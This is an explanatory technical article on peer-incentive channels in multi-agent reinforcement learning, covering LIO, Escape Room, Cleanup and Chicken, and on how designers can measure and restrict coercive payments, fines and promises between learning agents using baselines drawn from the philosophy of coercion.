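# Limiting how learning agents pay and penalise each other, to prevent coercion

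## How learning agents reward and penalise each other, and how this becomes coercive

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn at the same time in one environment, each from its own rewards. Normally the environment alone sets those rewards. Some designs add a peer-incentive channel, which is any means by which one agent (the payer) directly changes the reward another agent (the recipient) receives. A payer can use the channel to reward helpful behaviour, and selfish learners have reached cooperation this way that they did not reach without it. A payer can also use it to coerce, either by threatening to cut another agent's reward or by rewarding that agent for helping against a third. A designer therefore has to decide how much to restrict the channel.

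### Why selfish learners fail to cooperate

A reinforcement learning agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. After some experience, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. The algorithm does not take other agents' rewards into account.

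That omission does harm in a social dilemma, where what is best for each agent is bad for the group. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that gives each player −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting gives a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two selfish learners end up with −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) counts a game as a social dilemma only if it has at least one of two motives, greed and fear, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. Greed is present if exploiting a cooperator gives a player more than cooperating with it, and fear is present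 if mutual defection is better for a player than being the only cooperator.

Yang and colleagues also devised a small game called Escape Room. In its two-player form, one agent must pull a lever before the other can leave by a door. An agent gets a reward of −1 for pulling the lever, 10 for leaving by the open door, −1 for walking to the closed door and 0 for standing still. The best joint reward is 9, but the agent that pulls the lever gets −1, when it could have had 0 by standing still. In the experiments, ordinary selfish learners therefore either stayed at the start or went for the door, and their joint return was negative.

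Cleanup is a larger test of the same problem. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a grid world in which agents gather apples worth 1 each. Waste collects in the water that feeds the orchard, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow. Cleaning earns nothing, and while one agent cleans, the others eat the apples that its work makes possible. In this original version, the five players could also fine each other with a punishment beam. Yang and colleagues' version disabled a related beam that temporarily removes an agent from play, so payments were the only direct way to reward or penalise another agent.

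### Learning to Incentivize Others

Yang and colleagues found that an agent does not reliably learn when to reward others if "give reward" is simply added to its available actions. The learning algorithm evaluates an action by the rewards that follow in the same episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, in later episodes. The algorithm therefore counts the payment against the payer at once but never credits it with the later benefit. Yang and colleagues' own method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), trains the payments separately and explicitly accounts for how the recipient learns.

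In LIO, each agent has a policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes in the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a payment to each of them. Every payment lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, so an agent can pay others or withhold payment but cannot fine them. Yang and colleagues set the maximum at 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup, enough to outweigh what a recipient gives up by cooperating.

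Second, the recipient's total reward is the sum of what the environment gives and what the other agents send. For recipient $j$,

$$r^j = r^{j,\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i, a^{-i}),$$

where $\eta^i$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$'s incentive function, $o^i$ for what agent $i$ observes and $a^{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else. The recipient cannot refuse any term in that sum.

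Third, the recipient learns from the total as if all of it came from the environment. It plays an episode $\tau^j$ and moves its policy parameters $\theta^j$ in the direction that raises the total:

$$\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \beta f(\tau^j, \theta^j, \eta^{-j}).$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size and $f$ is the ordinary learning update. Since the payments are part of the reward, the recipient's new policy depends on the payers' parameters $\eta^{-j}$.

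Fourth, all the agents play a second episode with their updated policies, and each payer adjusts its incentive function to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r^{\,i,\text{env}}_t\Big] - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \lVert r_{\eta^i} \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the payer's own environmental reward in the second episode, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The second is the sum of the payments it made in the first episode, weighted by $\alpha$. The objective does not include the recipient's welfare. To find which way to adjust payments, the algorithm multiplies the effect of a change in payment on the recipient's policy by the effect of that policy change on the payer's return. Payments fall to zero before any agent has learned from them if $\alpha$ is too large, but nothing discourages useless payments if it is zero.

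The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to work out exactly. Let $\eta_C$ be what the payer gives for cooperation and $\eta_D$ what it gives for defection. Yang and colleagues show that one learning step changes the recipient's probability of cooperating in proportion to

$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1,$$

where the 1 is the advantage of defecting. The payer's own step always raises $\eta_C$ and lowers $\eta_D$ by the same amount, because it gains 2 whenever the other player cooperates. From this they prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

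The formula also shows how coercion can enter, because the two payments affect the recipient's update only through their difference. A fine of 1.5 for defecting therefore changes the recipient's policy in the same direction and by the same amount as a payment of 1.5 for cooperating, even though the fine makes an agent that refuses poorer, while the payment makes one that complies richer. In this idealised analysis, which leaves out the cost of giving, the payer's update lowers $\eta_D$ at every step. Without a floor at zero, $\eta_D$ would become negative, and the payer would learn to fine defection without anyone having designed it to.

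With the floor in place, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint return of 9 in Escape Room, and groups of three, in which two must pull the lever, came close to their best of 8. In Cleanup, one agent took up cleaning while the other gathered nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that could not give incentives, the LIO agent used its own incentives to get the other to cooperate but defected itself. Their joint reward was near −3, compared with about −2 for two LIO agents.

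Yang and colleagues left open how to prevent an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) sketches one way this could happen, in a game where apples regrow only near other apples. An agent with unlimited gifts to hand out could keep most of the orchard for itself by rewarding the others for exploring too little, without penalising anyone. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reports a measured case in which a LIO recipient ended with less than it would have earned by learning alone.

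Learned incentive functions began with LIO, and by 2026 peer incentives for trained agents included penalties as well as rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents using LIO cooperated much less in most of its test games once the scale of the environment's rewards changed during training. Other work uses language models that are instructed rather than trained. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models nearly always defect in one-shot dilemmas, but when the players could propose and vote on payment contracts, they achieved about 80% of the gain from full cooperation.

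### Offers, threats, extortion and bribes

Telling a fair proposal from a coercive one requires a baseline, the situation against which an agent counts as better or worse off. One candidate is training with no channel. In Escape Room, suppose agent B's baseline is the 0 it gets by standing still, and agent A wants to leave by the door.

An offer is a conditional proposal that leaves the recipient no worse off than the baseline if it refuses. Suppose A proposes to pay B 2 for pulling the lever. B gives up 1 by pulling, its opportunity cost, so it ends with 1 if it pulls and stays at its baseline of 0 if it refuses. B gains from any payment above 1. A proposal to pay 0.5 would still be an offer, but B would do better to refuse it.

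A threat is a conditional proposal that leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline if it refuses. If A threatens to take 2 from B unless B pulls the lever, B loses 2 by refusing and 1 by pulling, so it pulls and ends at −1. Using a threat to get an agent to act is coercion. The earlier offer left A with 8 and B with 1, assuming A paid B out of its own reward, while the threat leaves A with 10 and B with −1. The joint return is 9 in both cases, so an experimenter who reports only the total cannot distinguish the offer from the threat.

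Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain a payment or other benefit. The simplest case involves no special mechanism for rewarding or penalising other agents. Agent A threatens to take 3 from agent B unless B hands over 2. B pays, so A gains 2 and B loses 2, and nothing new is produced.

Bribery means paying an agent to act against someone to whom it owes a duty. Suppose C employs B to guard apples worth 5, and A pays B 2 to look away while A takes them. A gains 3, B gains 2 on top of its wage, and C loses 5. A's offer to B is a good one, because B could refuse it and lose nothing. The bribe is wrong because B owes C a duty to guard the apples. Agents in a training environment rarely owe each other duties, so the nearest case there is payment for harm to a third party, meaning anyone affected by a payment who neither makes nor receives it. The gains and losses from the payment would be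 the same if B were a passer-by whom A paid 2 to open the gate.

Learning agents rarely state their offers or threats. The incentive function is itself the conditional proposal, and the recipient learns its terms by trying different actions and seeing what reward follows. A trained system can therefore contain a threat without any readable message.

### The choices open to a designer

Six choices determine which of these proposals a channel can carry. LIO has an answer to each, chosen mainly to make learning work.

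| Choice | Question | Answer in LIO |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Can an agent lower another's reward, or only raise it? | Only raise it |
| Cost | What does the payer lose by giving? | A weighted cost in the incentive function's objective, with no deduction from the reward its policy learns from |
| Size | How large can one payment be? | At most 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup |
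| Consent | Can the recipient refuse? | No |
| Enforcement | What holds the payer to its promise? | Nothing; payments can change at every update |
| Forbidden conditions | Are there acts for which no agent may pay? | None |

*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) separates the sender's cost from the effect on the target. By that accounting, a reward that costs the sender 1 and gives the target 3 raises the total payoff by 2, while a punishment that costs the sender 1 and takes 3 from the target lowers it by 4, because nobody receives what the target loses. Penalties can still encourage cooperation. In a scheme that Altmann and colleagues propose, a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma effectively swaps payoffs with the player it exploited, which makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. But the scheme relies on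 honest reports about rewards, and they acknowledge that false reports could impose undeserved penalties.

In Escape Room, limiting payments to less than 1 would rule out every offer worth accepting, while a high limit would allow serious threats if payments could be negative. A right to refuse protects the recipient, but it does not protect C in the apples example.

Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which one player can take a safe payoff of 1 or choose an action that earns it nothing and gives the other player 10. If the second player promises to pay 5 for that action and keeps the promise, both get 5. Once the first player has acted, though, the second would do better to keep all 10. The promise therefore works only as a commitment, which is a promise or threat that its maker cannot withdraw after the other agent has acted. A designer who adds commitment to a channel that allows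 penalties makes extortionists' threats credible as well as honest offers of payment.

A channel with sensible answers to the first five questions would still allow A's payment to the guard, because the payment is positive, A bears its full cost, it is small, B is glad to have it, and A can be held to it. Only a rule about what the money is for would stop it.

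## Measuring coercion against a baseline

The same words can express a threat or an offer. A robber in an alley might say "Your money or your life", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that a drug company could put the same proposal to a patient and save the patient's life. Both proposals have the form "I will bring about this consequence if and only if you do that". They differ in how the recipient would have fared otherwise, so applying a rule against coercion requires a baseline.

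### Nozick's account and its two baselines

The modern debate starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Somewhat simplified, Nozick's view is that P coerces Q out of an action if P aims to stop Q from taking it and tells Q that P will respond with a consequence that makes taking the action less attractive than not taking it. Q must also find this credible and refrain from the action partly to avoid the consequence. Only the conditional consequence and the recipient's change in behaviour because of it apply to a learned incentive function, which has no aim and sends no message.

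Whether such a consequence is a threat depends on the baseline, which Nozick described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean what someone would predict or what someone is entitled to, and the two meanings give different answers in Nozick's best-known case. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the beating that would otherwise have happened, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to.

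When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one. The philosopher Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case, but customers would prefer free electricity, so by that standard an ordinary warning to cut off customers who don't pay is coercive. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* is the usual starting point for later work, uses a moral test. On this test, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and it is coercive if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Critics of such tests, as Kiener explains in *Coercion*, reply that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is also coercing someone, however legitimate the threat.

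A designer can find the predicted baseline for trained agents by running an experiment, but has to choose the moral baseline, because the agents have only the entitlements that someone assigns them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a formal way to write down a moral baseline. Each situation has a default utility $d$, and an act harms an agent if the agent ends below $d$ and the act caused that outcome in place of a better one. For example, a diner who decides not to tip plausibly harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default would include one, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing $d$, and they regard the room for disagreement as a merit of the definition.

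The designer's choice of baseline affects how much cooperation agents can sustain by paying and fining each other. In the game Cleanup, agents gather apples, but somebody has to clear the waste. Suppose one agent fines another for eating apples without ever cleaning. If the baseline entitles every agent to whatever it can gather, the fine is a threat and the rule forbids it. If the baseline entitles an agent only to what it would get while doing its share of the cleaning, the fine takes nothing the agent was owed, so the rule allows it.

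### Three ways to compute a predicted baseline

A designer can compute a predicted baseline for trained agents in at least three ways. The first is to retrain all of them from scratch with no channel, which takes one extra set of training runs. The second is to set a single payer's incentives to zero and replay the game with every policy held fixed, which takes almost no extra computation. The third is to set that payer's incentives to zero and let every agent learn again, which takes an extra set of training runs for each suspected payer.

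The same proposal can count as coercive under one of the three baselines but not under another. The table applies them to Escape Room, where agent A wants to leave by the door and agent B loses 1 by pulling the lever. It assumes that B, left alone, learns to stand still and earns 0.

| What happens | B's return now | B's return if it refuses | Baseline: no channel | Baseline: A's incentives removed, policies fixed | Baseline: A's incentives removed, all relearn |
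|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays B 2 for pulling | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A fines B 2 for not pulling | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A and a third agent, C, each fine B 2 for not pulling | −1 | −4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A paid B 2 until B had learned to pull, then stopped | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 from scratch; −1 if B starts from its present policy and never unlearns it |

With policies fixed, B keeps pulling the lever whatever A does, so the baseline is −1 in every row. B's measured loss from the fine is then zero, because B obeys and A never collects. The replay instead measures how much of B's present income comes from A, which is 2 in the top row and zero in the others.

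Retraining without the channel reveals B's loss of 1 in all three bad cases, but it does not identify the agent responsible. Relearning without A's incentives can attribute the loss to A, unless C makes the same threat. B would then still pull the lever because of C's threat, and A would appear harmless. Philosophers of causation call this kind of problem preemption. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so simply comparing what happens with and without the heart attack would suggest that it did him no harm. In a system with several payers, a designer can guard against this error by also removing their incentives in groups.

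The procedures sometimes classify the same proposal differently, as a threat or as an offer. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, selfish learners end at −2 each. If A cooperates and fines B 1.5 for defecting, B gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. Both are better than −2, so the fine is part of an offer when measured against the no-channel baseline. If A's fine is removed but both policies stay fixed, the two keep cooperating and B gets −1. Defecting under the fine leaves B worse off than that, so the fine counts as a threat. If both players relearn without the fine, A has no reason to keep cooperating, so the baseline returns to −2 and the fine is again part of an offer. A designer who banned threats by the fixed-policy standard would therefore ban a fine that leaves both players better off than they would be without any channel.

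According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. That approach is sensible here too. The no-channel baseline is suited to deciding whether to have a channel, and relearning without one payer is suited to deciding whether to restrict that payer. The replay takes little compute and can supplement both, but it is a poor test for coercion on its own.

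### Chelărescu's exploitation metric

Chelărescu, whose 2021 master's thesis found a LIO recipient worse off than it would have been on its own, used the no-channel baseline. For agent $i$ in training episode $t$, the thesis defines exploitation as

$$e^i_t = \max\big(0,\; G^i_{t,\text{independent}} - G^i_{t,\text{LIO}}\big).$$

The first $G$ is the return of an independent learner, which receives only the environment's rewards. The second is the return of an agent trained with LIO, including the payments it receives and less those it makes. The metric is the larger of zero and the first return minus the second, so it counts losses but not gains.

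Chelărescu could not use the original Escape Room to show exploitation. The open door gave a reward of 10, and independent learners both went to the door because they had occasionally found it open during exploration. They ended at −1 each. An agent that pulls the lever without being paid also gets −1, so the metric would be zero. Chelărescu therefore cut the door reward to 1.1. Independent learners then learned to stand still and earned 0 each, the best they can do without cooperating.

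In this version, one of two LIO agents collected the whole reward at the door, and the other finished below 0. The second agent kept pulling the lever even though its partner had stopped paying it to. Chelărescu attributes this to the cost of payments to the payer, which learns to reduce them once the recipient's policy has settled. The recipient could in principle learn to stop pulling the lever, but in this experiment it did not.

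In the altered game, the best joint return is 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves both agents at least as well off as standing still. In the original game, any payment from 1 up to LIO's limit of 2 would do so. The experiment shows that LIO can leave a recipient worse off than having no channel would, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens when the joint return is larger.

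Cleanup gave the opposite result. One LIO agent cleaned while the other gathered apples and paid it. The cleaner's return was about +100 and the payer's about −60, compared with about +5 each for independent learners. The combined return rose from 10 to 40, but the payer earned 65 less than an independent learner, so the metric is 65 for the payer and zero for the cleaner. Whenever the payer reduced its payments, the cleaner stopped cleaning.

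That hardly counts as coercion by the cleaner, because an agent that stops work when its pay falls is declining an offer, and the payer could have stopped paying and returned to something like its baseline. A likelier cause is the weight that LIO's incentive function gives to the cost of paying. Chelărescu kept LIO's default settings, and in Cleanup Yang and colleagues set that weight at 0.0001, so giving away an apple's worth of reward barely changes the objective that governs payments.

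Neither loss can have come from a fine, because LIO's payments cannot fall below zero. One came from the payer withdrawing a reward and the other from overspending, but a genuine threat would have produced the same kind of loss. The metric therefore detects that an agent is worse off without showing why. The evidence for it is also thin, since it comes from two small two-player games and Chelărescu does not report the number of runs. Because the metric compares the two learners episode by episode, it can also be positive early in training merely because LIO learns more slowly. Chelărescu devised it to judge a remedy, an added action that lets recipients reject payments, and it is adequate for that limited purpose.

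### Threats that leave no record

Searching the payment log for fines mostly finds the threats that failed. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) makes the same point about sanctions between states. A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they begin, so most successful coercion should happen without sanctions being imposed. Scholars who count only imposed sanctions will therefore conclude that sanctions seldom work.

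The same selection affects a peer-incentive channel. Early in training, A fines B for refusing. Once B learns to comply, the fines stop. Kiener notes that most theorists say coercion has occurred only when the victim gives in, and in those cases the log contains almost no fines.

During training, the log of fines still has some entries, because learners keep trying actions at random. In two-player Escape Room, Yang and colleagues' agents still choose at random among the three actions 10% of the time at the end of training. A recipient that otherwise always pulls the lever will therefore do something else in about 7% of its choices. If each refusal brings a fine of 2, the average fine in the log is about 0.13, which is small even though the threat of the fine governs the other 93% of choices. Once the designer switches exploration off, the log shows no fines at all.

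The remedy is to query the incentive function about actions that the recipient did not take. Since those actions are among its inputs, a designer can supply the same observation with a different action and read off the payment. In a game with a single move, let $a^*$ be the action that the payer favours. The best that the recipient can do by refusing is

$$V_{\text{refuse}} = \max_{a \neq a^*}\big[\, r^{\text{env}}(a) + r_\eta(o, a)\,\big],$$

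where $r^{\text{env}}(a)$ is what the environment gives for action $a$ and $r_\eta(o,a)$ is what the payer adds or subtracts. If this value is below the baseline, the payer is making a threat. In the table above it is −2 when A fines B, and 0 when A has merely stopped paying, although B's actual return is −1 in both cases. Used together, the exploitation metric and the refusal value can separate the two situations that the metric alone confuses. In a longer game the designer has to estimate the refusal value by training a fresh recipient against the payer's frozen incentive function, with the favoured behaviour ruled out.

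Changing one input is not always enough. In Cleanup, LIO's incentive function receives an image of the map and a flag for each agent that fires its cleaning beam. The flag is the same whether the beam hits waste or misses, so only a realistic image can distinguish the two. To produce such images, Yang and colleagues paired the apple-gathering agent with three scripted partners. One moved about in the river without cleaning, another cleaned successfully, and the third fired the beam but missed. The researchers repeated the test at intervals during training, with 20 episodes each time.

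After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 training episodes, the gatherer paid the successful cleaner significantly more than the one that missed. After 40,000, it also paid for misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that the incentive function had "forgotten" the difference because the gatherer's real partner by then cleaned so reliably. In Escape Room, where agents explored more, the payments stayed correct.

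Yang and colleagues tested whether the payments rewarded the right behaviour. Adding a scripted partner that refuses and then does the best it can for itself would let the same method test for threats, but their result from late in training points to a problem with this use. Once a threat has succeeded, the payer rarely meets a refusal, so its response to refusal can become inaccurate. A probe at the end of training may therefore detect a fine that no longer benefits the payer, or miss one that secured obedience 20,000 episodes earlier. Probing at regular checkpoints avoids much of this problem because it detects the threat while the recipient is still learning to obey.

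Threats between language models are easier to find when the models state them in words. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to identify any coercive threat in a text and judge whether it involves burning money. In a worked example, a threat to relocate someone by force counts as coercive but doesn't involve burning money. A learned incentive function has no text to read, so a designer has to probe it.

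### How baselines fail

A game may have several stable outcomes without a channel for payments and penalties. In the original Escape Room, for instance, independent learners either stood still or rushed for the door. An agent that pulls the lever unpaid and scores −1 is 1 worse off than learners that stood still, but no worse off than learners that rushed. With a single baseline run, whether the agent counts as coerced therefore depends on which outcome that run happened to reach.

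Averaging over many runs brings a different problem, which Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate with two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but the second kills some who would have recovered without it, a tenth of all patients. Richens and colleagues therefore compute the shortfall against a default action case by case and average afterwards:

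$$\text{expected harm} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\big].$$

Chelărescu's metric also depends on whether harm is calculated from average returns or calculated for each run and then averaged. Suppose a channel leaves a recipient 2 above its baseline in half of all runs and 2 below it in the other half. The average returns with and without the channel are equal, so a metric computed from them is zero, but the expected harm is 1 because the recipient loses 2 in half the runs. Calculating harm for each run requires knowing what would have happened without the channel. Doctors have the same problem, since they cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A designer with a simulator can come closer by starting each pair of runs from the same random seed, although the runs drift apart once the agents act differently.

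Baselines also go out of date when rewards change. Altmann and colleagues found that changing rewards undermine cooperation among LIO agents, and they list altered specifications, shifts in supply and demand, and faulty sensors as possible causes of such changes. Suppose independent learners in an orchard once earned 5 each but would earn only 2 in this year's poor season. An agent that earns 4 this season with the channel looks exploited because it earns 1 less than the old baseline, but the channel has made it better off by 2.

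Constantly updating the baseline from recent behaviour can make ordinary bargaining look like coercion. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has made a worse offer, not a threat. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead, which removes the proposer's part in the situation. For trained agents, the nearest equivalent is to remove one payer's incentives.

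Recent behaviour is also something that a payer can manipulate. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed agents that return favours and injuries, so each has to estimate how much another's action helped or hurt it. They measure the influence of agent $i$'s action on agent $j$ as

$$VI_{i|j} = Q_j(s, \mathbf{a}) - \mathbb{E}_{a^i \sim \pi^i}\big[Q_j(s, (\mathbf{a}^{-i}, a^i))\big].$$

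Here $Q_j$ is the return that $j$ can expect in situation $s$ given everyone's actions $\mathbf{a}$. The subtracted term is the baseline, which is that return averaged over $i$'s usual behaviour. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from many past episodes and update it only periodically, because an adversary could easily manipulate a baseline that followed the latest episode.

Updating the baseline slowly only delays the problem if the adversary is persistent. Suppose A takes 2 from B in nine steps out of ten. The baseline settles at −1.8, so each fine counts as an injury of only 0.2 and each step without one counts as a favour of 1.8. Over ten steps the injuries and favours cancel out, and A appears to have done B neither good nor harm. A could then make the same kind of proposal as the slave owner, to stop the fines if B pulls the lever, and this measure would count it as an offer.

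Retraining the agents without the channel for payments and fines keeps A's fines from affecting the baseline, but A can still worsen B's position by ordinary actions. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute islander a job at starvation wages while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. The wage is better than nothing, but Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive because he compares it with the islander's situation without the employer's interference. An agent that blocks the way to an orchard and then charges for entry is acting like the employer. If it would block the way even without the channel, the retrained baseline includes the blocking, and a designer has to run the game again with blocking disabled.

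## Allowing only positive payments

The simplest restriction on incentives between agents is a ban on negative ones, so that agents can add to each other's rewards but never subtract from them. LIO has this restriction, which rules out the most obvious threat in Escape Room, that agent A will fine agent B for not pulling the lever. A can still withhold payment, but B can then stand still and keep its reward of 0.

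The refusal value from the previous section, the most that a recipient can get without taking the action $a^*$ that the payer wants, shows how far this protection goes. If payments are never negative, then

$$V_{\text{refuse}} \;\ge\; \max_{a \neq a^*} r^{\text{env}}(a).$$

A recipient that refuses therefore gets at least its environment reward for refusing. But that reward usually depends on what the other agents are doing, and positive payments can change their behaviour.

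### Why penalties suit a payer

An agent that threatens a fine gives up nothing if the threat works, whereas an agent that promises a reward must pay it every time the recipient earns it. In Escape Room, A ends with 10 if it controls B by a fine and with 8 if it pays B 2. Even if each fine also cost A 1, A would spend only 0.07 on average once B had learned to obey, rather than the 2 it would pay as a reward, because B would refuse by accident about 7% of the time at the exploration rate that Yang and colleagues used.

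Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, derive the cost of punishing for a whole group. Each agent can contribute to a public good, defect, stay out, or contribute and also pay $k$ to punish each defector. For agent $i$, the pull of learning towards punishing, minus the pull towards contributing without punishing, is

$$-k\sum_{j \neq i}\theta^{j,D},$$

where $\theta^{j,D}$ is the probability that agent $j$ defects. The expression is negative as long as anyone might defect, so agents learn to leave punishment to others. But it shrinks towards zero as defection disappears. If the agents rewarded contributors instead, the sum would run over contributors, and the cost would be highest when everyone cooperated.

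### A promise that costs nothing

A payer can get the same advantage by promising a positive payment for an outcome that will not occur. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Before they play, player 1 makes a binding promise to pay 20 to player 2 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. Each cell in the table gives player 1's payoff first.

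| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs without the promise | Payoffs with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves | Swerves | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Swerves | Goes straight | 1, 2 | −19, 22 |
| Goes straight | Swerves | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Goes straight | Goes straight | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Without the promise, the group's total payoff is highest, at 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its action alone. With the promise, it is no longer an equilibrium. If player 2 swerves, player 1 now gets 2 by going straight and 0 by swerving. If player 2 goes straight, player 1 gets −10 by going straight and −19 by swerving. Going straight is therefore a dominant strategy for player 1, meaning that it is better whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then gets −10 by going straight and 0 by swerving, so it swerves.

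Player 1 ends with 2 instead of 1, player 2 ends with 0 instead of 2, and the total falls to 2. Player 1 never pays the 20, because it never swerves. Any promise above 11 would have worked as well, since it would bring player 1's payoff from swerving below −10.

A ban on negative payments does not rule out this promise, and a designer who reads the incentive function will see only a large reward to player 2 for going straight. The harm comes from how the promise changes player 1's own behaviour. To detect it, the designer has to compute player 2's refusal value using the behaviour player 1 has learned under the promise. In that calculation, player 2 gets −10 from going straight instead of 22.

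The manoeuvre works only if the promise binds player 1 and the payment is deducted from the reward that player 1 uses to learn how to act. LIO meets neither condition, so a LIO agent would choose between swerving and going straight as if it had promised nothing. Deducting payments from the payer's reward helps make the promise effective here, even though it looks like a safeguard.

A learning agent would occasionally pay the 20, because it keeps trying other actions. Player 1 owes the payment only if it swerves and player 2 goes straight in the same round. If each player departs from its usual action 5% of the time, that happens in 0.25% of rounds and costs player 1 an average of 0.05 per round.

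The problem also arises in games other than Chicken. The economists Jackson and Wilkie showed that when players can make unlimited promises simultaneously, even a game with an efficient equilibrium can end up with only inefficient ones. Geffner and colleagues build on this result. Their remedy still allows promises but lets players increase them only in small, capped steps.

### Withdrawn payments and hired harm

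A payer can also put pressure on a recipient by stopping a payment the recipient has come to depend on. Suppose B earns 5 a season from its own patch of apple trees, and A pays it 6 to clean the river instead. While B cleans, other agents take over the patch, so B could now earn only 1 there. A then cuts the payment to 2. B keeps cleaning because 2 is better than 1. But B earned 5 before the payment channel existed, and refusing would leave it 4 below that baseline, so A's new terms are a threat even though every payment is positive.

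In Chelărescu's altered Escape Room, the recipient went on pulling the lever after its partner stopped paying, although it could have stood still for a reward of 0. How long behaviour outlasts the payments that produced it depends on the game. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained a planner outside the game to reward and punish the players, and then switched it off. In some games the players kept cooperating, while in others they still needed incentives, though in decreasing amounts. Cooperation that continues without incentives is desirable if it benefits everyone who takes part, but it is a problem in the lever game because the unpaid work benefits only the agent at the door.

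With a third agent in the game, A can use positive payments to get the same result as the forbidden fine. Suppose C can take an ordinary action that destroys 2 of B's reward without reducing C's own. A promises to pay C 1 for doing this whenever B doesn't pull the lever. B now loses 2 by not pulling and 1 by pulling, so it pulls, and A never has to pay C. B could pay C not to destroy its reward, but it would have to offer more than 1, which is more than it loses by pulling the lever.

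### The two-player theorem

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) proves that when two players use learning agents that can make positive payments, neither player ends up worse off than without payments. This at first seems to contradict the Chicken example. Whether a designer can rely on the theorem depends on the model used to prove it.

In that model, each player is a user who has a learning agent play a game many times on the user's behalf. Before play starts, user $i$ chooses a payment policy $p_{ij}(s)$, which fixes how much its agent pays agent $j$ after each combination of actions $s$. Payments lie between 0 and a large maximum $M$ that is the same for everyone. In round $t$, agent $i$ receives

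$$v_i^t = u_i(s^t) + \sum_{j \neq i}\big(p_{ji}(s^t) - p_{ij}(s^t)\big),$$

where $u_i$ is its payoff in the original game. Each payment is budget-balanced, because the payer loses exactly what the recipient gains. The agents are no-regret learners. Over a long run, such a learner's average payoff is at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero.

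Kolumbus and colleagues begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents learn to defect and earn 1/3 each. If user 1's agent pays user 2's agent slightly more than 1/3 whenever it cooperates, user 2's agent learns to cooperate while user 1's agent keeps defecting. User 1 then earns almost 5/3 and user 2 slightly more than 1/3. Both are better off, but nearly all the gain goes to user 1.

To make this an equilibrium between the users, user 1 also has its agent promise the maximum payment whenever that agent itself cooperates. This stops user 2 from paying user 1's agent to cooperate, and it costs user 1 nothing in the long run because its agent learns not to cooperate. The promise in Chicken works the same way. Here the promise leaves user 2 very slightly better off than without payments, but it also prevents user 2 from bargaining for more.

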